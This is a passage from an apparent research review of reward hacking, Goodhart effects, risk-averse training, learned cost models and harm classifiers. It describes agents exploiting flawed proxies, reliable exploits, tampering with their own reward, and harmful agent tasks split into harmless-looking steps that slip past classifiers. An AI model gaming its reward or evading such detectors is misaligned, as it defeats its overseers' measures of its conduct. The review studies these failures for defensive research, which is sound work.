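For example, at r = 0.6, a policy with E[P] = 2 and χ² = 5 has a worst-case return of 0.4, while a more aggressive policy with E[P] = 3 and χ² = 25 has a worst-case return of −1.4. The second policy has the better worst case only if r is above about 0.95. Liu, Sun and Zheng prove that the new policy's true improvement over the base policy is at least this worst-case value if the true reward is in the set and the new policy does only things that the base policy sometimes does.

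Laidlaw and colleagues had already proposed a similar method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), which maximizes the proxy return minus a multiple of √χ². The max-min formula differs because it subtracts E[P]² from χ², so it does not penalize the part of the agent's change in behaviour that the proxy measures.

Liu, Sun and Zheng also developed a linear version, which considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features. It rules out many implausible worst cases and shows which features a policy neglects. They tested the general version in five environments, including the traffic, epidemic and insulin-dosing simulations that Pan and colleagues had used, but tested the linear version only in the traffic and epidemic simulations. The agents trained only on the proxy and achieved the following average true rewards, where higher is better.

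| Environment | Base policy | ORPO | Max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −675 |
| Epidemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −9.9 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 | not tested |
| Language model | 16.0 | 16.5 | 16.3 | not tested |

Neither ORPO nor max-min is better overall under the true reward. ORPO had an advantage because the researchers chose its settings by looking at the true reward, which nobody could do in practice. But in the epidemic environment, ORPO scored below the base policy, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Max-min scored above the base policy in all five environments.

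The gap is much larger under the worst reward in the set. In traffic, ORPO's worst-case return was about −19,600 and max-min's was −268. In the epidemic, the figures were about −5.3 million and −63. But the base policy always scores 0 on this scale, and the max-min policies had negative worst-case returns in all five environments, so the theorem didn't guarantee that any of them would improve on the base policy. Training also failed to find the best policy under the max-min objective, since an agent can always get 0 by copying the base policy.

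The results depend heavily on r, which nobody knows in advance. In the tomato environment, max-min achieved a true reward of 8.2 at r = 0.4, but only 0.1 at r = 0.1 and 0.2 at r = 0.7, compared with 6.0 for the base policy. In traffic, it beat the base policy only at r = 0.3 and r = 0.4. Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest starting with a moderate value.

They also tested an ensemble of reward models on the language task. It reached the highest proxy score of any method, −0.17, compared with −0.21 for max-min and −0.23 for ORPO. Yet it improved the true reward over the base policy by only 0.15, compared with 0.35 for max-min and 0.54 for ORPO. We would expect this if the reward models in an ensemble share some of their errors.

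### Discounting rewards that look unreliable

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses two signs that a reward may be wrong. One is disagreement among five estimates of an action's long-run value, and the other is disagreement among people who rate the action. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

score = μ / (1 + λ(a · σ₁ + b · σ₂))

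μ is the average of the five estimates, σ₁ is their standard deviation, and σ₂ is the standard deviation of the human ratings. With the settings in the experiments, λ = 2 and a = b = 0.5, the score is μ/(1 + σ₁ + σ₂). An action worth 12 with σ₁ = σ₂ = 1 scores 4, so the agent would rather take an action that is certain to be worth 5.

The formula produces caution only when values are positive. With the same uncertainty, an action worth −12 scores −4 and beats one that is certain to be worth −5. In a task where the agent mainly tries to limit losses, dividing by the uncertainty would make it prefer uncertain actions.

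Singha tested the method on grids where traps earned 4 points under the proxy but were bad under the true objective, and reaching the goal earned 10. On the largest grid, a standard agent visited traps about 4,290 times in the last 100 episodes of training, while the agent that discounted doubtful rewards visited them 274 times, or 94% fewer. Three algorithms that are cautious in other ways visited traps as often as the standard agent. On a simulated walking robot, the discounting agent's return stayed near 110, which Singha associates with stable walking. Standard agents reached about 350, apparently by exploiting flaws in the simulator.

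Three simulated raters supplied the human ratings in these experiments. Singha gave one rater's noise a standard deviation of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so the ratings partly revealed where the traps were. A version of the method without the ratings is a fairer test, and on the smallest grid it visited traps about 4 times, compared with 16 for the standard agent and almost none for the full method. Measuring both kinds of disagreement without discounting the reward barely helped, with 13.5 visits.

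Singha also reports that the gap between proxy and true return on this grid fell from 77.6 to 3.2, or by 96%. But the discounting agent's reported returns, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1, so the gap seems to have shrunk by 83%.

### When every candidate has the same blind spot

Singha assumes that the expected error in a reward is small wherever the estimates and the raters agree. Ensembles and posteriors over rewards need a similar assumption, and the main objection to all of these methods is that it can fail. In the opening example, suppose that the true penalty for the surface is 50 but the robot lacks the candidate with that penalty. The remaining two candidates give crossing scores of 10 and 60, and the detour scores 7 under both. Crossing is better under every candidate, so the robot crosses however cautious it is. Adding more candidates makes no difference if none of them penalizes the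 surface.

A candidate can also be included but have too little credence to affect the robot's choice. With CVaR at α = 0.1, the robot takes the detour if it gives the harmful candidate at least 0.6% credence. A robot that plans for the worst case in a sample of 100 candidates would miss a candidate with 0.6% credence 55% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example of how the true reward can be missing from the candidates from the start. If the robot described each cell of Lavaland only by the red, green and blue values of its colour, probably no weighted sum of the three would match what the designer wants. Their model also assumes that designers make independent errors. If designers consistently forget the people who live next to the robot's route, every candidate reward may omit harm to them, and then risk aversion over the candidates would fail to penalize that harm,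 just as risk aversion over outcomes does.

One reply is to widen the set of candidates. This makes the set more likely to include the truth, but it also adds implausible candidates, and a robot that plans for the worst case ignores how unlikely they are. Suppose the delivery robot gets a fourth candidate, with 1% credence taken from the harmless one, under which the detour scores −53 and crossing scores 10. The worst case is now −53 for the detour and −40 for crossing, so the robot crosses the dangerous surface. CVaR at α = 0.1 handles the addition better because it takes credence into account. It gives 1 for the detour and −40 for crossing, so the robot takes the detour.

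Another reply is to define the candidates on raw observations instead of the designer's categories. This helped in Lavaland, where the robot avoided lava far more reliably with the raw numbers than with a classifier that had no label for it. But it works only if the harm shows up in the observations. If a camera never records the people next door, a route that disturbs them looks the same as one that doesn't, so every candidate rewards both equally.

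The agent can also stay close to known behaviour, as it does under the max-min method and under the penalty that Coste and colleagues added to their ensembles. It then doesn't need a candidate reward that penalizes the danger, because any unfamiliar behaviour counts against a plan. In Liu, Sun and Zheng's epidemic experiment, the linear version of max-min guaranteed an improvement of 0.65 over the base policy when it considered only the features in the proxy. When the worst case could also include the political cost of restrictions, which the proxy omits, the guarantee became a loss of 0.17. The general max-min policy scored worse, at −1.11, but adding the missing feature didn't change its score.

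Staying close to known behaviour works only if the agent can recognize unfamiliar situations. In the epidemic and insulin simulations, the network meant to detect them found none under any policy, and Liu, Sun and Zheng suspect that it may have missed rare ones. The base policy must also be acceptable, because the guarantee only compares the agent with it. If the robot's usual route already disturbs the neighbours, a robot that stays close to that route will keep disturbing them. The guarantee also no longer holds if a large omitted harm makes the true correlation lower than the assumed r.

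People can also supply information that the candidate reward functions lack. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would need to ask designers follow-up questions, partly because a cautious robot avoids a pot of gold as readily as lava. Liampas (2023) built such a system for grid worlds in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*. The robot collects the new environments it meets into batches and asks a person which of several reward functions would work best in each. It updates its credences after every answer and plans cautiously until it has learned how to treat a new feature. But the person can only choose among the reward functions offered, so if all of them ignore a harm, the person cannot report it.

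## Whether proxies fail in the best outcomes or the worst

Risk-averse training gives extra weight to an agent's lowest-scoring runs, so small errors in those scores can count up to 1/α times as much as they would in an average. Whether that is dangerous depends on how accurate proxies are at low scores. Most of the theory behind Goodhart's law instead concerns what happens to the true objective as an optimizer reaches very high proxy scores.

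The theory also concerns a different distribution. It usually ranks the options an optimizer could choose, such as policies or answers, and studies the highest-ranked ones, whereas a risk measure ranks the runs of one policy and gives more weight to the lowest-ranked ones. An agent that maximizes CVaR scores each policy by its worst runs and then picks the policy with the highest score, so it could be misled by errors in the worst runs or in the top-scoring policies.

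### Very high scores and heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy score as the true value plus an error. They study training with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a new policy P has moved from the original policy Q:

KL = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

Developers use this penalty to keep a language model close to text on which its reward model is accurate. Whether it works depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Kwa and colleagues prove that if proxy scores are heavy-tailed under the original policy, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

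The proof works by moving a small amount of probability to very high scores. Suppose the original policy's score exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1, so that its average is 1.5. Raising the probability of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds about 15 to the average, with a KL divergence of 0.15. Raising the probability of a score above one million to 0.001% also adds about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.0003. If scores followed a standard normal distribution instead, a KL divergence of 0.15 could raise the average by at most 0.55.

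If the true value is light-tailed, a policy this close to the original can't have improved it much, so nearly all of the gain in the proxy score is error. Kwa and colleagues call it catastrophic Goodhart when the proxy score rises without limit but the true value ends up no higher than before training.

Risk aversion is a good defence against this particular policy. The policy behaves like the original in 99% of runs, so its rare huge scores barely raise CVaR at α = 0.05, and entropic risk with β = −0.05 includes only about 0.2 of the extra 15. To raise CVaR to 1,000, at least 95% of an agent's runs would have to score that high, which takes a KL divergence of at least 19.5.

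Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores looked roughly normally distributed for 16,000 texts written by a language model, but were ambiguous for random strings of tokens. The smaller model's scores for random strings looked roughly normally distributed. A search for high-scoring strings found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. A policy that produced this string in 1% of runs would raise its average score by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of more than 13. This is evidence against heavy tails in those two models, although they could search only a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

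Yet reward models with apparently light tails still suffer from over-optimization. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because errors depend on the true value. In one of their examples, the true value follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high scores come almost entirely from that middle range, so pushing the score higher can't raise the average true value above 1.

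### Weak, strong and benign Goodhart effects

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart effect, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong one, in which it does harm. Suppose options have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each option's proxy score is its true value plus an independent error. An optimizer keeps only the options whose proxy score is above a cut-off. The table compares an exponential error, which averages 0.1, with a power-law error, which is at least 0.1 and exceeds x with probability proportional to 1/x³.

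| Lowest proxy score accepted | Average true value, exponential error | Average true value, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

Raising the cut-off doesn't change the average true value when the error is exponential, but when the error follows a power law, the average falls back towards 0.5, which is what a random choice would give. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with power-law errors, keeping fewer than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive even when the correlation between the proxy and the goal is 0.99.

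They also simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimate how strongly past recommendations shape a user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The version that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, where the highest score was 56,539.

The outcome can be worse if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is heaviest where the goal is worst. As the optimizer selects for higher proxy scores, the average value of the goal falls without limit. A risk measure would not detect this decline if the resulting runs all scored well.

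*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops the assumption of independence in two cases. In one, the goal and the error are jointly normal, and the goal varies more than the error. If the optimizer accepts only proxy scores above a high threshold m, the average value of the goal is then roughly

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) · m

Here a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the average is 0.8m when c = 0 and 0.68m when c = 0.4. The goal keeps improving in both cases, even though its correlation with the proxy among the selected options falls to zero. The paper calls this a benign Goodhart effect.

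In the other case, the goal is exponentially distributed with an average of 1, and a power-law error tends to be large when the goal is small. For one choice of error, the average value of the goal falls roughly as 1/m², to about 0.01 at m = 10. With a lighter power-law tail, it can fall as 1/m⁴. So a lighter tail isn't always safer, because the result also depends on which options have the large errors.

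### Choosing the best of many answers

Best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score, makes it easy to see which scores matter. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express its average true value as

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N · uᴺ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1

Q(u) is the average true value of answers at quantile u of the proxy score. With N = 64, about half of the chosen answers come from the top 1% of scores, and the bottom half of the distribution has almost no weight. If the reward model's ranking of answers in the bottom half were random, best-of-64 would perform almost as well.

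Gui and colleagues prove that when errors are independent and true values are bounded, normal errors let best-of-N approach the highest true value as N grows. With exponential-tailed errors, the true value of the chosen answer levels off, and with power-law errors it returns to the average for a random answer. But even normal errors can make best-of-N worse than random choice if they are largest for the worst answers. One simulated proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly, yet performance still declined at large N.

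On real data, failures among the highest-scoring answers were uncommon. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, for 65 combinations. The highest-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than average in only six combinations, all in code generation. Some of these failures were large. With one reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave an accuracy 16.5 percentage points lower than choosing at random.

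Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when such a decline sets in. They assume that the scores of correct and wrong answers each follow a normal distribution. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, more samples help at first and then do harm. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

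n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If the means differ by 1.5 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is e^4.5, or about 90. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, n* is about 66 million.

The same model also applies to low scores. Suppose half of all answers are correct. Correct answers have a mean score of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5.

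| Proxy score | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| −2 | 99% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 6 | 85% |

Wrong answers dominate both extremes because their scores are more spread out. The proxy therefore fails at the top but is very reliable at the bottom, which is what a defender of risk aversion would hope for. If the standard deviations were swapped, the top would be reliable, but 71% of answers with a score of −4 would be correct, so low scores would mostly be false alarms. The proxy's reliability at each extreme thus depends on whether bad or harmless outcomes receive the more variable scores.

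The shape of the upper tail could help determine how cautious a system should be. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates this shape for each prompt from the highest-scoring answers and uses it to choose between more optimistic and more pessimistic selection. But the scores alone may not be enough. In tests by Gui and colleagues, a simple measure of the spread of the top scores did worse than chance at predicting where a limit on N would help, while a measure that used the true labels did very well. They did not test *Best-of-Tails*.

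### Training moves the low scores too

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chasing the Tail* that over-optimization comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region. They consider training to maximize the average proxy reward minus w times the KL divergence from the original policy. The best policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(r/w), where r is its proxy reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Because this multiplier grows exponentially with proxy reward, errors in scoring high-reward responses matter most.

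Risk-averse training follows a different formula. If the objective is CVaR of the proxy reward minus the same kind of penalty, the best policy multiplies each original probability by

exp(−max(b − r, 0) / (αw))

where b is the α-quantile of the trained policy's own scores. Responses above b keep their original proportions to one another, and those below it lose probability exponentially. This sounds as though errors at the bottom should matter most, but training also raises b.

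The table applies both formulas to a case where the proxy rewards of the original policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The risk-averse policy uses α = 0.1, and both policies have a KL divergence of 1.3. Each figure is the probability that a response from the trained policy is truly better than a random response from the original policy.

| Error in the proxy | Maximizing the mean | Maximizing CVaR |
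|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 87.6% |
| Order of the worst 30% reversed | 90.0% | 87.6% |
| Order of the best 30% reversed | 77.5% | 82.3% |

Both policies have almost stopped producing the worst original responses, so errors about those responses don't hurt them. Errors about the best responses do, but the risk-averse policy loses about 5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for the other policy, because it concentrates less on the very highest scores. By the end of training, b is 0.78, so even among the lowest-scoring tenth of its responses, most would have ranked in the top 30% before training.

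Risk-averse training therefore relies on the proxy's accuracy at low scores mainly when an agent can't avoid those scores by choosing different actions. A language model can stop writing a certain kind of answer, but a delivery robot can't stop other vehicles from braking suddenly, so some of its runs will keep scoring badly and CVaR will keep weighting them. The proxy's errors at low scores also matter early in training, when low-scoring responses are still common. Ni and Lai point out that wrong preference labels can change which runs form the lower tail.

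### How often the worst runs coincide

An overall correlation between the proxy and the truth can hide large disagreements about which runs are the worst. A more direct measure is the probability that the true return is among its worst fraction p of runs, given that the proxy return is among its own worst fraction p. The limit as p approaches zero is the lower tail dependence:

λ = lim P(truth in its worst p | proxy in its worst p)

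Since both events have probability p, the same number also gives the share of truly worst runs that the proxy identifies.

Suppose the two returns follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9. The probability is 69% for the worst 10% of runs, 54% for the worst 1% and 44% for the worst 0.1%. In the limit it is zero, as *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) shows for normal dependence of any strength short of perfect correlation. The same source gives a formula for Student's t-distribution, which is bell-shaped but has heavier tails:

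λ = 2 · T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)))

Here ρ is the correlation, ν is the number of degrees of freedom, which is lower for heavier tails, and T is the cumulative distribution function of a t-distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With ρ = 0.9 and ν = 4, λ is 63%. Because λ also depends on ν, two proxies with the same correlation can differ greatly in how well they identify the very worst runs.

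*Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* warns that two normal variables with zero tail dependence don't become fully independent in the extremes. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the true return, it still identifies 44% of the worst 0.1% of runs, compared with 0.1% for a random guess. Many of the runs it wrongly includes are also bad. The true return averages 2.40 standard deviations below the mean in the proxy's worst 1% of runs, compared with 2.67 below in the truly worst 1%. The proxy may therefore be accurate enough for a risk-averse agent that cares about average losses in the tail.

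A proxy's behavior in the upper tail doesn't establish how it behaves in the lower tail. Normal and t-distributions are symmetric, so their tail dependence is the same at both ends. But *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* describes the Hüsler–Reiss distribution, which has tail dependence only at the top. When its parameter is 1, tail dependence is 62% for the highest values and zero for the lowest. A proxy with this pattern would look excellent in a best-of-N test and be much less useful for finding disasters.

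### Rewards that level off

A concave utility function reduces the benefit of an extreme score, and one with an upper limit caps it. If the training reward can never exceed 1, a proxy score of one million is worth hardly more than a score of 10, and rare huge errors can't dominate the average. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested several such functions in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. Their own method subtracts the score of a reference answer from the proxy score and applies the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Moving from 1 to 2 points above the reference then adds 0.15 to the reward, while moving from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, and had another model compare its answers from before and after reinforcement learning. The win rates below are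 adjusted for length, and 50% means no change.

| Training reward | Very high scores | Very low scores | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | Keep adding | Keep subtracting | 0.1% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the mean | Level off | Level off | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | Level off | Keep subtracting | 47.6% |
| Sigmoid | Level off | Level off | 70.8% |

Training on the raw score made the model's answers worse even as its proxy reward kept rising. Clipping was no better, probably because its limits moved with the scores. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues found that a fixed ceiling did reduce reward hacking.

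The logarithm of a sigmoid is the closest of these to a risk-averse utility because it is concave everywhere and keeps penalizing worse scores. It avoided the collapse but didn't improve on the original model by this measure. The plain sigmoid did much better, but the two methods also used different reference scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each function's shape.

The sigmoid isn't a risk-averse utility, because it is convex below the reference. A fall from 6 to 100 points below the reference lowers the reward by just 0.002, so the agent is penalized little more for a catastrophe than for a poor answer. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses once its designers clip its rewards. To limit reward hacking while still penalizing disasters more than poor answers, designers would need a function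 that levels off only at the top, as exponential utility does.

### Exploits that work every time

Flattening high scores reduces the gain from an exploit, but it doesn't change which of two certain scores is higher. Suppose honest work always earns a proxy return of 10, and an exploit with a true value of −20 always earns 15. Since neither return varies, an agent picks the exploit under every risk measure. The traffic agent that blocks the on-ramps to keep a highway clear could do so on every run, so risk aversion might not stop it.

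A risk-averse agent can prefer a reliable exploit to doing the task as intended, even when the task has a higher average return, just as risk aversion led an agent to choose the steady policy that harmed bystanders over the harmless one with variable returns. Real tasks often depend on chance or on other people, whereas a flaw in a scoring rule may work the same way on every run. If an agent can tamper with its own reward, doing so might be its most reliable exploit.

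Bounded rewards help here only when combined with something else, such as a KL penalty. Under a sigmoid, guaranteed scores of 10 and 15 above the reference differ by less than 0.0001, so even a weak penalty could outweigh the exploit's advantage if honest work stays closer to the original policy. But honest work must also reach the flat part of the curve. If it scores 1 and the exploit scores 5, the exploit still earns 0.26 more.

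### Evidence from low scores

Some experiments compare proxies at high and low scores. Zhang and colleagues tested rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. They measured how often a rubric agreed with a stronger model about which of two answers was better. Agreement was 66% to 70% for pairs of weaker answers, but 40% to 49% for pairs of stronger answers. They counted ties as errors, so agreement below 50% doesn't show that rubrics did worse than guessing. Revising the rubrics to distinguish between excellent answers helped most with the stronger answers. A single revision did not prevent early over-optimization, but repeated revisions with several varied pairs of excellent answers delayed it.

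Fu and colleagues likewise report that low-reward regions were relatively safe to optimize and that reward hacking was a greater danger at high rewards. Both findings support the idea that risk-averse training would rely on the more accurate part of the proxy. But the low-scoring answers in these experiments were ordinary weak answers, such as those from a model early in training, so the experiments provide little evidence about how a proxy would score a deleted database or a collision that happens once in a thousand runs.

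A process reward model estimates, after each step of a solution, how likely the solution is to succeed. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that such models consistently overestimated success, especially for weaker language models and harder problems. The scores are therefore most inflated where failure is most likely, so an agent that used them to find its worst runs could miss some.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a more general reason for concern, though they describe the argument as speculative. They define the error as the proxy score minus the true value. If a disaster lowers the true value by 1,000 and leaves the proxy score unchanged, the error grows by 1,000. The largest positive errors may therefore occur mostly in the outcomes with the lowest true value. The proxy's lowest scores could then be perfectly accurate and still include none of these disasters.

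A useful first step would be to reuse the public set of answers from the test by Gui and colleagues, since those answers have both proxy scores and correct labels. Gui and colleagues show how often the highest-scoring eighth of answers is correct. Repeating the calculation for the lowest-scoring eighth would show which reward models are reliable there. However, wrong answers to test problems are common, so studying rare disasters would require a separate experiment.

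Researchers could test this with a simulated task that has an exact true return and some hazards the agent can't eliminate. They would fit a reward model to part of the data, then train one agent to maximize its average score and another to maximize its CVaR, both with the same KL divergence. With 40,000 test runs of each agent, the 1% with the lowest proxy scores would contain 400 runs, enough to estimate their overlap with the worst 1% by true return to within about five percentage points. If the CVaR agent had a higher true CVaR than the other agent, risk aversion would have protected against real losses despite the flawed proxy. If training raised the CVaR agent's proxy CVaR but lowered its true CVaR, that would be a Goodhart effect in the lower tail.

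## Whether learned rewards and cost models can be trusted in rare states

A risk-averse agent needs its reward to be accurate on the runs that go badly, but a learned reward is based on the least data about those runs. Suppose designers label 1,000 runs and a hazard occurs in 1% of them. The model then learns about the hazard from about ten examples. By chance, the number of examples falls between 5 and 16 in about 95% of such datasets, so the hazard can look three times as common in one dataset as in another. If one hazardous run in ten is far worse than the rest, 37% of datasets contain none of these worst runs.

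The model has to learn from these ten examples which features of a run make it dangerous and how much harm the run does. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether it has learned this, because a model that classifies every run as safe is right 99% of the time. Simulating more runs helps only if somebody labels them.

The labels also tend to come from ordinary behaviour, which rarely reaches dangerous states. In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated robot moves through a maze with hazardous areas while a cost model learns where they are. After 30,000 steps of initial training, the model identified only 20–30% of the hazardous states, and it needed about 500,000 steps to become competent.

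Training then changes the agent's behaviour. A robot that learns to take corners more tightly spends more time close to obstacles than it did in the runs its designers labelled, so it relies on the model's predictions in places where the model had few training examples.

### Unsafe tails when the cost is exact

Tails are hard to control even when the cost is perfectly accurate. Tetteh and Fleming worked in Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks that add to a run's cost whenever the robot breaks a safety rule. They set a budget of 25 per run, ran each trained policy 100 times, and called it tail-safe if the average cost of its ten worst runs was within that budget.

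They first tested five standard safety algorithms on three navigation tasks. In the worst tenth of runs, the mean cost was 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. On the easiest task, the algorithms with the highest returns, about 25, also exceeded the budget, with mean costs of 47 to 52. The one algorithm with a mean cost within the budget had a return of only 2.9.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stronger kinds of constraint:

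- The agent pursues reward only where a network predicts that it can stay safe.
- The agent sees how much of its budget remains and receives a penalty instead of reward once it has overspent.
- The penalty on cost rises when the worst tenth of recent training runs exceeds the budget.
- A network predicts the distribution of future cost for each action, and the agent pays a penalty based on the worst part of it.

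In navigation tasks with many hazards, the returns of all four fell towards zero as the penalties grew stronger, but the average cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130.

The result was different in two locomotion tasks that penalize a robot for each step above a speed limit. The table compares a standard algorithm, SAC-Lagrangian, with OQ-SAC, which penalizes the predicted tail and explores more optimistically.

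| Task | Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (locomotion) | SAC-Lagrangian | 3,255 | 308 | 597 |
| HalfCheetah (locomotion) | OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 0 |
| Hopper (locomotion) | SAC-Lagrangian | 1,164 | 70 | 97 |
| Hopper (locomotion) | OQ-SAC | 877 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| PointGoal2 (navigation) | SAC-Lagrangian | −0.2 | 55 | 475 |
| PointGoal2 (navigation) | OQ-SAC | 4.6 | 58 | 358 |
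| PointButton1 (navigation) | SAC-Lagrangian | −2.6 | 45 | 245 |
| PointButton1 (navigation) | OQ-SAC | 1.2 | 99 | 397 |

Tail safety on the two locomotion tasks did not require the full OQ-SAC algorithm. A version that penalized only the mean cost was also tail-safe on both, and so was SAC-Lagrangian in a single training run per task with a lower budget. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that tail safety depends on whether the agent can often complete a run that is both safe and rewarding. OQ-SAC stayed within the budget in every HalfCheetah run they examined, with a median return of 2,931, but in only 7% of PointButton1 runs. A running robot can usually slow down a little and still earn most of its reward, but a navigating robot may need to go where the hazards are.

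They also varied the number of hazards in one navigation task. The average cost in the worst tenth of runs was 41 with one hazard, 177 with eight and 397 with sixteen. With two hazards, 94% of runs were safe, but the worst tenth still averaged 116. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the trend is only suggestive.

The simulator sets the cost in all these experiments, so a misspecified cost can't explain the failures. Scarce data might explain them, because the algorithms predict future cost using networks trained on few extreme runs. Some versions drew a quarter of their training examples from the highest-cost tenth of recorded steps, but this did not make the navigation tasks safe. An agent with a learned cost model has the same problem, and errors in the cost model add to it.

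### When the cost is learned from comparisons

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, measured what those further errors do. Their agents learned a cost from people's judgements about which of two runs was safer and whether each run was acceptable. The standard method gives a run a learned cost C, with zero as the limit, and treats the probability that the run is unsafe as

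P(unsafe) = σ(C) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶜ)

When C reaches 5, the model already assigns a 99.3% probability that the run is unsafe. Training then does little to raise C further, whether the run exceeded the true limit slightly or tenfold. The model can therefore rank runs correctly and still underestimate the costs of the worst ones. This matters in robot navigation because one collision often leads to others, which gives the true costs a heavy tail.

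Li and colleagues propose a "dead zone", which raises the learned costs of unsafe runs by replacing σ(C) with σ(C − δ) for those runs. They also collect new labels while the agent trains. The table shows the trained agents' true average cost.

| Task | True limit | Agent given the true cost | Standard learned cost | Dead zone and new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
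| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

With the standard learned cost, agents exceeded the limit by 20% to 35%, although their cost models predicted that they were within it. The new labels helped correct this, since without them the dead-zone agents still exceeded the limit, with costs of 22.7 on Goal and 37.5 on Push. A dead zone of δ = 1 worked well, but δ = 2 made agents too cautious.

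These errors are averages, and the error in the tail could be much larger. If the whole 7-point excess on Goal came from the worst tenth of runs, the learned cost would understate the average cost of those runs by 70 points. Learned costs can also be too high. Another method that learned from people's feedback kept the cost on Goal down to 8.2, but its return was 5.8, compared with 23.4 for the repaired method. Li and colleagues assume that people label runs without mistakes, so results with real raters may be worse.

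### How well detectors recognize unusual harm

For language models, the score for harm often comes from a classifier, and published test results for these classifiers vary widely. *AgentHazard* (2026) breaks harmful tasks for computer-using agents into steps that each look harmless. When classifiers read only the first step, none flagged more than 5% of the tasks. When they read every step, the best flagged 27%, and three sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged 15% to 17%. The larger versions did little better, so the training data was probably the limit. The classifiers did not see the agent's actions, which might have revealed the harm.

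*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compares detectors, with each set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless prompts. ShieldGemma detected 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when the harmless ones were ordinary instructions, but only 15% to 31% when the harmless ones sounded dangerous. WildGuard detected at least 97.5% in every combination, so a good detector can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones that sound dangerous.

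Even WildGuard's result would leave many errors in the tail if harm were rare. Suppose 10 runs in 1,000 are harmful. A detector that finds nearly all of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 990 will flag about 20 runs, half of them harmless. If it finds only 31% of the harmful runs, about three-quarters of the flagged runs will be harmless. An agent that maximizes CVaR at a small α would then put much of its effort into avoiding harmless runs that the detector wrongly flagged.

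A detector's accuracy can also depend on the program the agent runs in. *HazardAuditor* (2026) introduces a classifier for complete records of an agent's actions. Claude Code and OpenClaw both let language models operate a computer, and the classifier's accuracy ranged from 93% for agents running in Claude Code to 83% for those in OpenClaw. The accuracy of an earlier stage of the classifier ranged from 91% to 67%. Some of the other detectors in the comparison rarely raised false alarms but missed most of the unsafe records.

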